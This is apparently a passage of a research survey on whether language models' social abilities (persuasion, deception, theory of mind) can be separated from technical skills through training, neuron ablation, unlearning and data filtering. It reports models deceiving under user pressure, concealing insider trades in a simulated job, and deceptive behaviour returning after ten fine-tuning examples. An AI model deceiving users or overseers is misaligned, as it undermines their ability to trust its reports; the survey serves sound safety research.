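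Models' willingness to deceive shows no clear trend as their technical skill increases. Claude Opus 5, which is newer and stronger than Claude Haiku 4.5, deceived less in tool use but more in coding. Models may also behave differently if they suspect a test, so these rates could understate how often they would deceive elsewhere. As with persuasion, post-training could probably lower the rates without removing the model's ability to deceive.

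A better test of ability would have each new model play the impostor against the same crew, ideally a human one, with instructions to deceive and no ready-made alibi. Researchers would compare the crew's suspicions with those in games where the impostor stayed silent. Repeating this with every release would let them measure progress in deception separately from better detection by the crew, faster killing by the impostor, or changes in the model's willingness to deceive.

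## Training one skill and measuring the other

A training experiment shows the cause of a difference in skill much more clearly than a comparison of finished models does. Researchers test a model on social and technical tasks, train a copy on only one kind, and test the copy on both. The two versions share their size and pre-training, so a change in the skill that wasn't trained must come from the extra training.

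If training a model to bargain also raises its mathematics scores, the two skills share something that training can improve. If only bargaining improves, a developer can add social skill on its own, although removing it might still damage other skills. Either result can mislead, because almost any extra training may teach a model to finish its answers or format them as the grading program expects. Researchers can control for this by giving another copy of the model the same training on tasks with no social content, but most of these experiments don't include such a copy.

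### Murder mysteries and mathematics

Cai, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *MARO*, trained models on murder-mystery games. Each player gets a script about a character's past, talks to the others, looks for clues and votes on who the murderer is. The murderer wins by escaping the vote. The training works like this:

1. Copies of the model play 100 games, and the vote decides which side won each one.
2. One side usually has more players, so the researchers pick equal numbers from the two sides at random.
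3. Everything a winner said or did gets the label "good", and everything a loser said or did gets the label "bad".
4. The researchers adjust the network to make the good actions more likely than they were in the original model, and the bad ones less likely.

The labels are crude because everything a winner says counts as good, even a clumsy remark. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 37.4% to 42.6% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and from 55.4% to 59.4% on school word problems. Gains in mathematics and instruction-following were typically 2.5 to 3.3 points, while factual knowledge hardly changed. The best results came from a complex setting, in which players received their scripts in instalments and the story took place in a fictional world.

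The MATH-500 gain is less certain than it looks. The margin of error on the difference is about 6 points if we treat the two scores as independent, though it should be somewhat narrower because both versions answered the same problems. The starting score is also suspiciously low. A smaller model from the next Qwen generation scored 73.4% on the same test in another study. The original Qwen2.5-7B may have lost marks on problems it could solve, and the training may have recovered some of those marks.

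It is also unclear how much the model improved at the game. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, rated the trained players' conversation more highly. But when trained villagers faced an untrained murderer, their win rate fell from 41% before training to 26% in the simpler setting, and from 58% to 43% in the complex one. Cai and colleagues attribute the villagers' losses to murderers who had learned to deceive, but that can't explain losses to an untrained murderer. The model therefore improved at mathematics while its villagers got worse at winning, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that social learning carried over.

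### Self-play

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, had a model play against itself at tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game. A win earns 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Some roles are easier than others, so the training program keeps a running average of the rewards for each role in each game, and subtracts it:

advantage = reward − average reward for that role

Suppose the player who moves first at tic-tac-toe averages 0.3. A win in that role has an advantage of 0.7, and a loss has an advantage of −1.3. The other player averages −0.3, so a win in that role has an advantage of 1.3. The program then makes everything the player wrote, including its reasoning, more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. When Liu and colleagues left out the separate averages, the model gradually stopped writing any reasoning.

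They tested each model on six sets of math problems and two tests of science and general knowledge. The average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, which had only been pre-trained, rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. Models that had already been post-trained gained far less. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 23.9% to 25.9%, and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model rose from 60.4% to 61.8%. The games may have mostly brought out abilities that ordinary post-training also brings out.

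The negotiation game probably wasn't the main cause. With poker alone, Qwen3-4B-Base reached 43.4%, so tic-tac-toe and negotiation together added only about a point. Poker players have to think about what the opponent might be holding, but in this version they bet or fold without talking. *Stratagem* (2026), which used similar games, also found that a mixture worked better than negotiation alone, averaging 47.2% over nine tests compared with 44.6%.

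Liu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to look for habits that appeared in both the games and the mathematics. The clearest was working through cases one by one, which appeared in 72% of game transcripts and 71% of mathematics solutions late in training. Calculating expected values appeared in 78% of the transcripts and 28% of the solutions. Both are technical habits that are also useful in a game against someone else.

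### Games that depend on talking

In *Breaking the Impasse*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) used three games in which the players have to talk. In the first, each player tries to trick the other into saying a secret word. In the second, players trade resources, and in the third, they split a sum of money.

Self-play tends to stall in such games. Once nearly every match ends the same way, the average reward equals the actual reward, so the advantage is zero and the model stops learning. Wang and colleagues' method, DEPT, detects stalling by comparing a fast moving average with a slow one and checking how varied the results are. When training stalls, DEPT gives less credit for the common result and more for the rare ones.

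The researchers compared DEPT with several other methods, including a version of GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that scores each attempt relative to others in its group. The comparison on Qwen3-4B-Base is especially useful because all the methods used the same games. The last column is the plain average of the six mathematics tests.

| Training | Wins at negotiation | Wins at the secret-word game | Mathematics |
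|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 3% | 30.2% |
| GRPO | 19% | 42% | 26.3% |
| DEPT | 32% | 57% | 36.0% |

With GRPO, the model got much better at both games but worse at mathematics, while with DEPT it improved at all three. Qwen3-8B-Base improved at mathematics with both methods, so GRPO doesn't always make a model worse at it. Still, the first model's results show that a model can become a better negotiator without becoming better at mathematics. The starting win rates of 1% and 3% are so low that some of the social gain must come from learning the rules and format of the games.

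Mathematics scores also improve after non-social training. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), Qwen3-4B-Base improved at mathematics after training on any of four kinds of reasoning data, including puzzles. Its logic and puzzle scores rose mainly when it practised on those tasks. *REASONING GYM* (2025) found that training on puzzle-like games raised algebra scores by 21.8%, even though the model made poor progress at the games themselves. A mathematics gain after training on a social game is therefore weak evidence that the social part helped.

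Coding might be a stricter test of transfer than mathematics. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that puzzle training improved mathematics but not coding. None of the experiments with murder mysteries, self-play or DEPT tested coding.

### Raising social skill without changing technical skill

The clearest evidence that the skills can separate comes from training a model to calm people down. *EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has Qwen3-Max play users who are grieving, pushing the model to break a rule, angry about its mistake or meeting it for the first time. After each reply, Qwen3-Max updates two numbers from 0 to 100, one for the user's negative emotion and one for the user's relationship with the model, and explains why. The final score is 100 for a realistic good outcome, 0 for no change and −100 for a breakdown.

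The training rewards the final score and gives extra credit to the replies that helped most. If a reply lowers the user's anger by 20 and improves the relationship by 10, its reward is (0.20 + 0.10) / 2, or 0.15. If the replies in that conversation averaged 0.05, this one is 0.10 above average. The researchers multiply that difference by 15 and add the result, 1.5, to the reply's credit. Replies below the average lose credit, so the adjustments cancel out over the conversation. Without this turn-by-turn feedback, the 8-billion-parameter model scored −4.9, compared with 22.4 for the full method.

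| Test | Qwen3-8B, before → after | Qwen3-32B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion management | −22.4 → 22.4 | 3.4 → 28.7 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 70.0 → 67.9 | 73.3 → 69.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 59.1 → 58.3 | 65.5 → 65.2 |
| HumanEval+ (coding) | 86.0 → 87.8 | 89.0 → 89.0 |

The social score rose sharply, and coding didn't get worse. AIME has only 30 problems, so the drops in mathematics amount to about one problem each. The larger model's 28.7 beat every commercial model tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 23.0, but its lead depended on the simulator it had trained with. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro played the user instead, the larger model scored 18.9 and Claude scored 24.0. Both trained models also improved on two outside tests of emotional skill, so they had learned more than how to score well with one simulator. However, all of these social and emotional scores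 come from other models, and managing someone's emotions is only part of what a persuader or negotiator does.

### Training for goals, bargains and persuasion

Other researchers have trained social skills without checking what happened to technical ones, but their results show how hard it is to establish that a social skill has improved.

*Sotopia-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses SOTOPIA, a set of role-plays in which two characters pursue private goals. After a conversation, GPT-4o rates how well a character achieved its goal from 0 to 10, then gives each remark a share of the credit from 0 to 1. A remark with a share of 0.5 in a conversation rated 8 earns 4. Remarks also earn credit for building the relationship and for finding things out. The researchers trained a reward model to predict this credit from the conversation so far, then used that model to train the agent.

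The agent, built on Qwen2.5-7B, scored 7.17 on the hardest role-plays, ahead of GPT-4o's 6.97. The agent's gain over an earlier method, SOTOPIA-π, was 0.97 points when GPT-4o did the scoring, but only 0.48 when humans did.

A later paper, *SocialRL* (2026), casts more doubt on the result. It compared an agent trained with the same method to a version of Qwen2.5-7B that had only learned to imitate example conversations. The agent scored 6.92 to the imitator's 5.17 when the conversation partner was Qwen2.5-7B, but 4.34 to the imitator's 5.11 when the partner was GPT-5.5. The agent may have learned what works on weak partners. Most of the successors to SOTOPIA-π that *SAVOIR* (2026) describes change how training divides credit or how long the model reasons, which wouldn't necessarily solve this problem.

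Training can also improve one part of a social skill while making another worse. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters to buy and sell. After imitating example negotiations, the models captured roughly twice the share of the surplus but closed fewer deals. Reinforcement learning against a stronger model then restored the number of deals but reduced the models' share of the surplus. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to a reward that didn't distinguish sensibly walking away from accepting a bad deal. They measured only bargaining, so we can't tell from the experiment whether mathematics or coding got worse.

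In the October 2026 experiment by Dalmiere and colleagues, a model improved after imitating persuasive arguments but not after further training on which ones had worked best. The model was a version of Llama 3.1 8B that someone had already modified to remove most of its tendency to refuse. It still wouldn't always write persuasive texts, so before either kind of training, the researchers trained it on conspiracy websites to make it comply.

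Imitation then increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations compared with the conspiracy stage. The last stage added only 0.03, but its learning rate was a hundredth of the first stage's, so it may have barely changed the model. The 0.30 is a better estimate of added skill than the first stage's effect, because the first stage changed the model's willingness to persuade, while the comparison model for the 0.30 was already willing. Even that estimate is uncertain, because GPT-4's texts did no better than neutral ones in this experiment, although GPT-4o was clearly persuasive in much larger studies. The experiment measured only attitude change, not whether coding or mathematics ability changed along with persuasion.

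### Training on mathematics and testing conversation

The reverse experiment would train a model on mathematics or code and then have it bargain, bluff or persuade. In the closest controlled study, *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested conversation instead. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. Some copies learned to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model, while another was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct answer.

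| Test | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average of four tests | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

The imitation column is for the copy trained on solutions with long reasoning. Both methods made the model much better at mathematics, but only reinforcement learning also improved its conversation and coding. Huan and colleagues found the same difference in a survey of more than 20 open reasoning models. The training method can therefore matter as much as the subject, so a loss or gain found in one experiment may not generalise to other training methods.

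Part of the damage from imitation seems to be a change in habits. When asked for a resignation email, the model trained to imitate solutions inserted words such as "wait" and "alternatively", as if it were still solving a problem. Its word choices differed noticeably from the original model's in 158 places, compared with 14 for the model trained with reinforcement learning. Habits like these can make a model fail a conversation test even when it understands the conversation.

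CoQA is also a poor substitute for a social test. The model answers a series of questions about a passage, which requires it to follow the conversation but not to work out what the other person believes or wants. Qwen3-14B-Base's starting score of 10% is so low that it was probably giving answers in the wrong form, so much of the 18-point gain may come from correcting that form.

For theory of mind, the evidence comes mainly from the earlier comparisons of reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts, which gave mixed results. Even direct training on theory-of-mind tests may not carry over to other such tests. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that improved dramatically on the tests it was trained on but not at all on unfamiliar ones. This is probably because models can solve many of the standard tests with shortcuts,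 as *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) reports. On tests without known shortcuts, reinforcement learning with written reasoning did help. If training on one theory-of-mind test doesn't improve scores on another, then finding that mathematics training doesn't improve them either would be weak evidence about whether the two skills are linked.

### How far the results reach

The table lists the main results. Gains are in points on each study's own scale, so their sizes are comparable only within a row.

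| Direction | Study | Base model | Change in trained skill | Change in the other skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social to technical | Cai and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Villagers' conversation rating +4.0; their wins down | MATH-500 +5.2 |
| Mixed games to technical | Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | Better at all three games | Eight-test average +10.5 |
| Social to technical | Wang and colleagues, GRPO | Qwen3-4B-Base | Negotiation wins +18 | Mathematics −3.9 |
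| Social to technical | Wang and colleagues, DEPT | Qwen3-4B-Base | Negotiation wins +31 | Mathematics +5.8 |
| Social to technical | Zhu, Huang and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | Emotion management +25.3 | AIME −3.7; coding 0.0 |
| Technical to conversation | Huan and colleagues, reinforcement learning | Qwen3-14B-Base | Mathematics +26.1 | CoQA +18.2 |
| Technical to conversation | Huan and colleagues, imitation | Qwen3-14B-Base | Mathematics +22.1 | CoQA −8.3 |

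Every model in the table comes from the Qwen family, and the largest has 32 billion parameters. Other families may not respond the same way, since Liu and colleagues found only a small gain in Llama. Leading models have also had far more post-training, which may leave less hidden mathematical skill for a game to bring out.

Practice at the games is partly practice at arithmetic or logic. A negotiator who values wood at 5 and gold at 12 has to add up the value of each offer before responding, and a player in a murder mystery has to check alibis against clues. The emotion-management task requires much less arithmetic or logic, and technical scores changed least after training on it. This is consistent with the idea that shared reasoning produces most of the transfer, but two studies with different methods and models are weak evidence for it.

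The training runs were also short. Each murder-mystery run took about six hours on four graphics cards, and the self-play runs lasted 400 steps. Side effects too small to measure in such short runs could build up over a developer's much longer training run. Both models that learned to manage emotions scored slightly lower on AIME afterward, which could be chance or the beginning of a real trade-off.

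## Locating and removing social ability inside a model

The training experiments raised one skill and checked what happened to the others. A developer who wants to limit a social skill has to remove it from a finished model or keep the model from learning it. That would be easiest if social and technical tasks used different parts of the network, which they partly do for simple social questions. But social understanding also seems to depend on parts that a model uses to read any text, and unlearning has so far been better at hiding skills and habits than at erasing them.

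### Tracing an answer to neurons

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer has an *attention* part, which carries information from one word to another, and a feed-forward part with about 30,000 *neurons* in a large model. A neuron produces one number, its activation, for each word-piece. To find the neurons behind an answer, researchers compare two prompts that are almost identical but have different answers:

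- Ali just won the competition. How does Ali feel? (joyful)
- Ali just lost the competition. How does Ali feel? (sad)

*Attribution patching* then gives every neuron an importance score:

importance = (activation with "won" − activation with "lost") × gradient

The gradient is how much the model's preference for "joyful" over "sad" would grow if the neuron's activation rose by one unit. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 with "won" and 1 with "lost", and its gradient is 0.2. Its importance is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4. A neuron with an activation of 5 in both cases has an importance of zero, however large its gradient, because it doesn't respond to the difference between the prompts.

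The method is fast because one calculation gives the gradients for all the neurons, but it assumes that a neuron's effect on the output is proportional to the change in its value. Researchers therefore check the result with *ablation*, which means disabling chosen parts of a model to see which abilities get worse. In one version, they run the "won" prompt but set the most important neurons to the values they had with "lost". If the model then answers "sad", its answer depended on those neurons.

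### Different neurons for different tasks

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to six open models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The 46 tasks came from four domains that neuroscientists associate with different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Formal reasoning covers arithmetic, logic and code, so it is close to technical ability.

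For each task, they picked the most important 0.1% of neurons, between 1,300 and 2,500 depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. With 2,000 neurons per task, two tasks would share about 460 neurons within a domain and 120 across domains. Two random sets of that size would share only about two, so even tasks from different domains overlap far more than they would by chance.

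In a stricter test, Han and colleagues chose neurons using one task and then ablated them while the model did a different one. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and 2.5 points when they did not.

| Domain of the ablated neurons | Tasks | Overlap within the domain | Loss on other tasks in the domain (points) | Loss on tasks in other domains (points) |
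|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 20 | 14.2% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical | 9 | 12.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social | 9 | 8.6% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The average loss of 25.9 points mostly reflects formal reasoning, which has so many tasks that it makes up about two-thirds of the same-domain pairs. If the four domains counted equally, the average loss would be about 19 points.

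Shared vocabulary, such as words about feelings in the social prompts and materials in the physical ones, is unlikely to fully explain why the tasks group together. GPT-2, a small model from 2019 that can't do most of the reasoning tasks, showed a clear division only between language and everything else. Grouping the tasks by sentence similarity also reproduced the four domains much less well than grouping them by shared neurons.

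### The weaker result for social tasks

Ablating social neurons lowered scores by only 7.9 points on other social tasks and by 2.0 points on non-social tasks. With nine social tasks, that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.074). Ablating neurons from the other three domains lowered scores on the social tasks by 3.7 points, almost half as much as ablating social neurons did. Han and colleagues don't explain why the 7.9-point drop was so small, but there are at least three plausible reasons.

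The social tasks may have little in common. They include naming an emotion, telling a boss from a subordinate and judging whether an act is moral. If a model handles these tasks separately, neurons chosen for one will matter little for the others. The low overlap within the domain fits this, as does the finding from *SOCIALGYM* that bluffing and catching a bluffer are different skills. A developer might then be able to remove one social skill and keep the rest, but would have to find each skill separately.

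Alternatively, a model may have many routes to the same answer. The link between "lost" and "sad" appears so often in ordinary text that thousands of neurons could each carry a little of it. Removing the skill would then require ablating many more neurons, which is costly. In Qwen2.5-32B, the researchers varied the number of ablated neurons and averaged the results over the four domains:

| Share of neurons ablated | Loss in the same domain (points) | Loss in other domains (points) |
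|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

Going from 0.1% to 5% of neurons slightly more than doubles the intended damage but makes the side effects eight times as large.

The third possibility is that much of the processing behind social ability happens where the researchers didn't look. They examined only feed-forward neurons, and only at the last token before the answer. Attention may already have gathered most of the relevant information by then.

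Even 7.9 points overestimates what a developer would achieve by disabling the neurons, because giving them their "lost" values also feeds the model evidence for the wrong answer. When the researchers set the social neurons in Qwen2.5-32B to zero instead, accuracy on other social tasks fell by 1.5 points, compared with 5.6 points for the misleading values. For formal reasoning, the loss was 6.2 points with zeros and 32.9 with misleading values. A developer could switch off the neurons for all nine social tasks together, which might lower accuracy further. In a single demonstration with physical reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B still wrote grammatical sentences about an overheated rubber band after losing 5% of its neurons, but got the physics wrong.

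The tasks are also very different from persuasion, negotiation or deception. In the belief task, the model reads that Ali sees a candle inside a bakery and is asked whether Ali believes or doubts that the candle is there. The model never has to separate what Ali believes from what is true. I think the study is fairly good evidence that models use mostly different neurons for simple social judgments and arithmetic, but very little evidence about their ability to influence people.

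### A model with a social module

Researchers can also build a model with social reasoning in its own module. AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) did this in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*. Their model has specialised modules, called experts, including one each for language, logic and social reasoning. It sends each word-piece to one expert, and a user can override that choice, for instance to favour social over logical reasoning.

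Removing an expert substantially lowered scores on tests in its own domain. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that removing the social expert improved the score on mathematics tests. On two broader collections of tests, they reported the best result from removing at most one expert, which makes gains look larger than if they had chosen what to remove before seeing the scores. The full model matched or beat comparable models on standard reasoning tests, so separating its abilities into experts seems to have done little harm to its performance.

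This is the most encouraging result for anyone who hopes to remove social ability and keep mathematics, but it is unclear how much social ability the social expert holds. The researchers borrowed tests that neuroscientists use to locate brain networks. These tests compare stories that require a given ability with closely matched stories that do not. The language test picked out the language expert and the reasoning test mainly picked out the logic expert, but the theory-of-mind test did not pick out the social expert. AlKhamissi and colleagues think their set of stories was probably too small. Another explanation is that some theory of mind ended up in the other experts, in which case removing the social expert would not remove all of it.

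### Machinery that social tasks share

A third study seemed at first to have found theory of mind in a tiny part of the network. In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) studied individual parameters instead of neurons. They estimated how much a small change to each parameter would affect the model's answers to false-belief questions. They selected the most sensitive parameters, dropped any that also mattered for predicting ordinary text, and replaced each of the rest with the average value of the other parameters in the same part of the network.

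In Llama 3.1 8B, changing at most four parameters in a million lowered accuracy on theory-of-mind questions from 60.6% to 50.9%. The model still predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. Changing the same number of parameters at random had no such effect. The drop is somewhat exaggerated because the researchers tried about 25 different amounts of damage on each model and reported the most harmful one.

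Most of the models also got worse at the broad exam MMLU and at repeating a passage word for word, so the damage was not specific to theory of mind. Wu and colleagues trace the damage to *rotary position encoding*, the method most of these models use to track each word's position in a text. The sensitive parameters were concentrated in the attention part of the network, where they help the model use those positions. Jamba, a model without rotary encoding, scored slightly higher after the same treatment (63.4%, up from 61.8%).

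The scores on individual question types also suggest that the models lost something more basic than theory of mind. After the damage, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B improved from 87.5% to 96% on false-belief questions like the one about the mislabelled bag of popcorn, but fell from 41% to 17% on control versions in which the character opens the bag. It had apparently become worse at noticing a detail that changes the answer. A programmer's assistant also needs to notice such details, so removing these parameters would be a poor way to limit social ability.

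This is compatible with the findings of Han and colleagues, who studied feed-forward neurons but not attention. A model could use the same attention mechanisms to read a story and a program, then use different neurons to work out the answer. Studying only the neurons would then make the two abilities look more separable than they are.

Theory of mind may also be hard to separate from *pragmatics*, understanding what a speaker intends beyond the literal words, such as that someone who says "it's cold in here" may want the window closed. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, tested 48 open models on 22 sets of theory-of-mind questions and 16 sets of pragmatics questions. The models' average scores on the two correlated at 0.68. The 95% interval is about 0.49 to 0.81 if the models are treated as independent, though models from the same family are not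 fully independent.

A correlation like this could come from general ability, as in the score tables that compare models of different sizes. Tsvilodub and colleagues partly addressed this by showing that a model's theory-of-mind score predicted its pragmatics score better than its general language score did, after they controlled for size and post-training. But they did not include a measure of general reasoning, so differences in general reasoning could still explain the link. They also looked inside the models for units that respond differently to stories that require theory of mind than to matched stories that don't. They call their evidence for shared mechanisms "suggestive", which seems right.

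If social and technical skill do share components inside a model, removing theory of mind might mainly harm abilities that mathematics scores don't measure. A model could still solve a well-specified equation but misread a customer who asks for "something simpler", because understanding the request requires guessing what the customer finds complicated. Most technical benchmarks state the problem precisely, so they would not detect this loss.

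### Unlearning a skill

Even if researchers knew exactly where a skill was, they would still have to make its removal last. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish suppressing a capability from removing it. A model doesn't normally use a suppressed skill, but a clever prompt or a little further training can bring it back. They argue that training a model to refuse, or to behave as raters prefer, mostly suppresses capabilities. Unlearning is meant to remove them, but they cite several studies in which unlearned knowledge returned.

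Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, studied how to remove technical skills and languages from models. Their best method records the activations of a layer's neurons while the model reads school mathematics problems, then sets a range around each neuron's average activation. If every neuron's activation falls within its range when a new question arrives, the program treats the question as mathematics and replies "Your query is not valid." In the last layer of Llama 3 8B, ranges of 15 to 20 standard deviations on either side of the average captured nearly all the mathematics problems and no coding problems.

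In most tests, this cut the score on the unwanted skill by more than 80% and other scores by less than 10%. But the skill remains in the network, so anyone with a copy of the model could restore its mathematics by deleting the check. The method may also work less well for social skills. Mathematics problems look alike from the first line, but a request for a persuasive letter looks much like a request for any other letter, and an attempt to manipulate someone may begin with a friendly question.

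The alternative is to change the network itself by intervening on neurons that the skill uses. Li and colleagues found that in the small model Gemma 2B, neurons that responded strongly to programming keywords also responded to numbers, so deleting them would have harmed the model's mathematics as well as its coding.

The right method also depends on what the developer wants to remove. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (Atil, Gupta and Passonneau, 2026) compared unlearning dangerous knowledge with unlearning toxic language in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. A common way to unlearn knowledge is to push the network's internal activity towards a random direction on hazardous text while keeping its activity on ordinary text unchanged. Applied to toxic language, this type of training reduced toxicity by only 2–3%, while a method designed for toxicity,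 which acted on nine layers at once, reduced it by 6–24%.

They also found that the pattern distinguishing toxic text changed from layer to layer and involved many neurons, so they could not delete toxicity as a single signal in one place. Persuasion draws on both knowledge and ways of speaking, so it isn't obvious that either method would work on it. Neither Atil and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tested this.

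### Unlearning deception

The closest experiment to removing a social skill is about deception. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) used two reasoning models with 32 billion parameters, QwQ-32B and a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. When asked neutrally, QwQ-32B correctly answers that the Concorde airliner was assembled at Filton. When it is instructed to please the user and the user suggests somewhere else, it agrees, even though its written reasoning contains the correct answer.

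The researchers collected cases like this in which the model answered truthfully without pressure but falsely under it. They then trained the model to give its honest, unpressured reply in the pressured situation, a method they call *counterfactual distillation*. This nearly eliminated the deception but also taught the model to ignore its instructions, because the replies it learned to copy came from conversations without the pressure.

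The solution, PACT, adds a sentence to the model's reasoning that acknowledges the pressure and states that the model will not give in to it. PACT also mixes in ordinary tasks in which the model should follow its instructions, such as playing a character or keeping a secret.

| Model | Training | Deceptive answers | Secrets kept, out of 30 | Harmless instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | Original | 66.6% | 27 | 94.2% |
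| QwQ-32B | Distillation | 0.7% | 2 | 74.8% |
| QwQ-32B | PACT | 1.0% | 28 | 93.6% |
| Qwen with R1's reasoning | Original | 50.4% | 28 | 82.4% |
| Qwen with R1's reasoning | Distillation | 2.5% | 2 | 54.8% |
| Qwen with R1's reasoning | PACT | 2.5% | 25 | 81.4% |

The secrets included surprise parties, confidential business news and story endings. After distillation, a model playing a friend who was in on the surprise often dropped the role and mentioned the party as one of several possibilities. Scores on school mathematics and MMLU changed no more than they vary between runs of the same model, so these technical tests did not reveal the problem. This is a good reason for developers to measure social side effects directly whenever they try to limit a social skill.

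The distilled models could still pretend in other harmless ways. The researchers gave the models 50 prompts that asked for role-play, fiction, bluffing in games, arguing an assigned side or deliberately wrong answers. The distilled models and the originals each failed no more than three. A model that can still play a poker professional who bluffs has kept at least some of its ability to deceive. The training mainly changed when the models deceived, so it succeeded in reducing their willingness to deceive but did not test whether the ability can be removed.

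Even that change was easy to reverse. Tang and Khanna trained the PACT models on just ten examples of deceptive answers and counted how often they repeated a user's false claim on other questions. The rate rose from 2.9% to 59.3% in QwQ-32B, compared with 71.1% before unlearning, and from 6.8% to 78.6% in the other model, compared with 63.1%. Examples about questions the models had never seen during unlearning worked about as well. By contrast, 100 steps of further training on honest answers left distilled models almost unchanged, so ordinary updates may not bring the behaviour back.

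A simple classifier that read the distilled models' internal activity could still tell pressured prompts from neutral ones at least 93% of the time. The training seemed to leave that signal in place and add an opposing push in the later layers, and a few steps of retraining were enough to cancel the push.

The researchers made the change last longer by simulating such attacks during distillation. The resulting models resisted ten deceptive examples, with rates of 4.0% and 10.7%, but 25 examples raised QwQ-32B's rate to about 85%. The added resistance also made the models less responsive to their instructions, and they kept only 2 and 12 of the 30 secrets.

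Retraining had mixed effects on other forms of deception. In a simulated trading job, several of the retrained models made fewer illegal insider trades, but none became less likely to conceal a trade it had made. Lying to please a user and covering up one's own conduct may need separate treatment. Different deception tests also ranked the same models differently.

### Filtering the training data

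A developer can avoid having to remove a skill by making sure the model never learns it. In *data filtering*, a program scores every document before pre-training and discards those likely to teach something dangerous. The usual example is hazardous biology, such as instructions for making a pathogen more lethal. Siddiqui and colleagues cite work describing filtering as an important part of making models resistant to tampering. An attacker can restore a suppressed habit with a few examples, but would have to teach missing knowledge from scratch.

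Hazardous biology is a fairly convenient target because the material uses specialised terms, experts can say which procedures are dangerous, and most users never need it. Filtering it is still difficult. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that the filter has to catch nearly every relevant document. If 50,000 documents describe a dangerous method and the filter finds 99% of them, the model still trains on 500. Much of biology is also useful for both medicine and weapons, and a model may be able to work out a missing step from harmless sources. If the skill survives, the developer has to change the filter and retrain the model, whereas unlearning can sometimes work from an incomplete set of examples.

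Social knowledge is harder to filter because it is almost everywhere. Characters in novels mislead one another, product reviewers try to persuade readers, and programmers on forums argue about whose fix is better. Suppose one document in 10,000 contains hazardous biology and the filter wrongly discards two harmless documents for each dangerous one. The developer would lose 0.03% of the data. But if a third of all documents show people arguing, bargaining or guessing at each other's motives, even a perfect filter would discard a third of the data, including many of the discussions from which a model learns to code.

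It is also unclear which documents teach a model to persuade. Matching capabilities to the data behind them is an open research problem, according to Siddiqui and colleagues, and the persuasion experiments suggest it is especially difficult for persuasion. The prompt that worked best in the largest of those experiments asked for facts and evidence. If a developer filtered out sales manuals, scam scripts and guides to influence, the model could still recall relevant facts and explain them clearly, and no developer would want to remove that ability.

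A narrow filter might help against specific tactics, such as the steps of a romance scam. Such tactics are closer to hazardous biology, since they follow recognisable scripts and few users need a model to carry them out. However, a model that has never seen a tactic might be worse at recognising it. Siddiqui and colleagues mention a related concern that removing all examples of an unwanted capability can leave a model with a poor internal picture of it, which makes the capability harder to control later.

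They recommend combining filtering and unlearning with restrictions on the finished system, such as input and output checks. The cap on reply length and speed that eliminated the AI's lead over elite debaters is one such restriction. A developer can apply it without finding persuasion inside the network, but it works only while the developer controls how the model runs, because anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without it.

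## Arguments for and against limiting social ability

The main argument for limiting social ability is that people can check an AI system's work more reliably if the system doesn't know how to please or mislead them. The main argument against is that most useful work requires some understanding of people. Keeping a model from learning about people would therefore make it much less useful. Limits on what it is willing to do, or on whom it can talk to, would reduce its usefulness much less, but they are usually easier to undo.

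### A system that knows little about people

*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) presents the case for avoiding "human models", meaning whatever a system learns in order to predict what people approve of, prefer or do. The paper is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that could do most intellectual work, but much of the argument also applies to weaker systems.

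Their example is a system that designs public transport for a new city. Engineers test it on invented cities, and it produces sensible-looking plans with supporting arguments. If the system has information about transport but none about its reviewers, a plan that looks good probably is good. If it also has information about what reviewers like, it can produce a bad plan that they approve.

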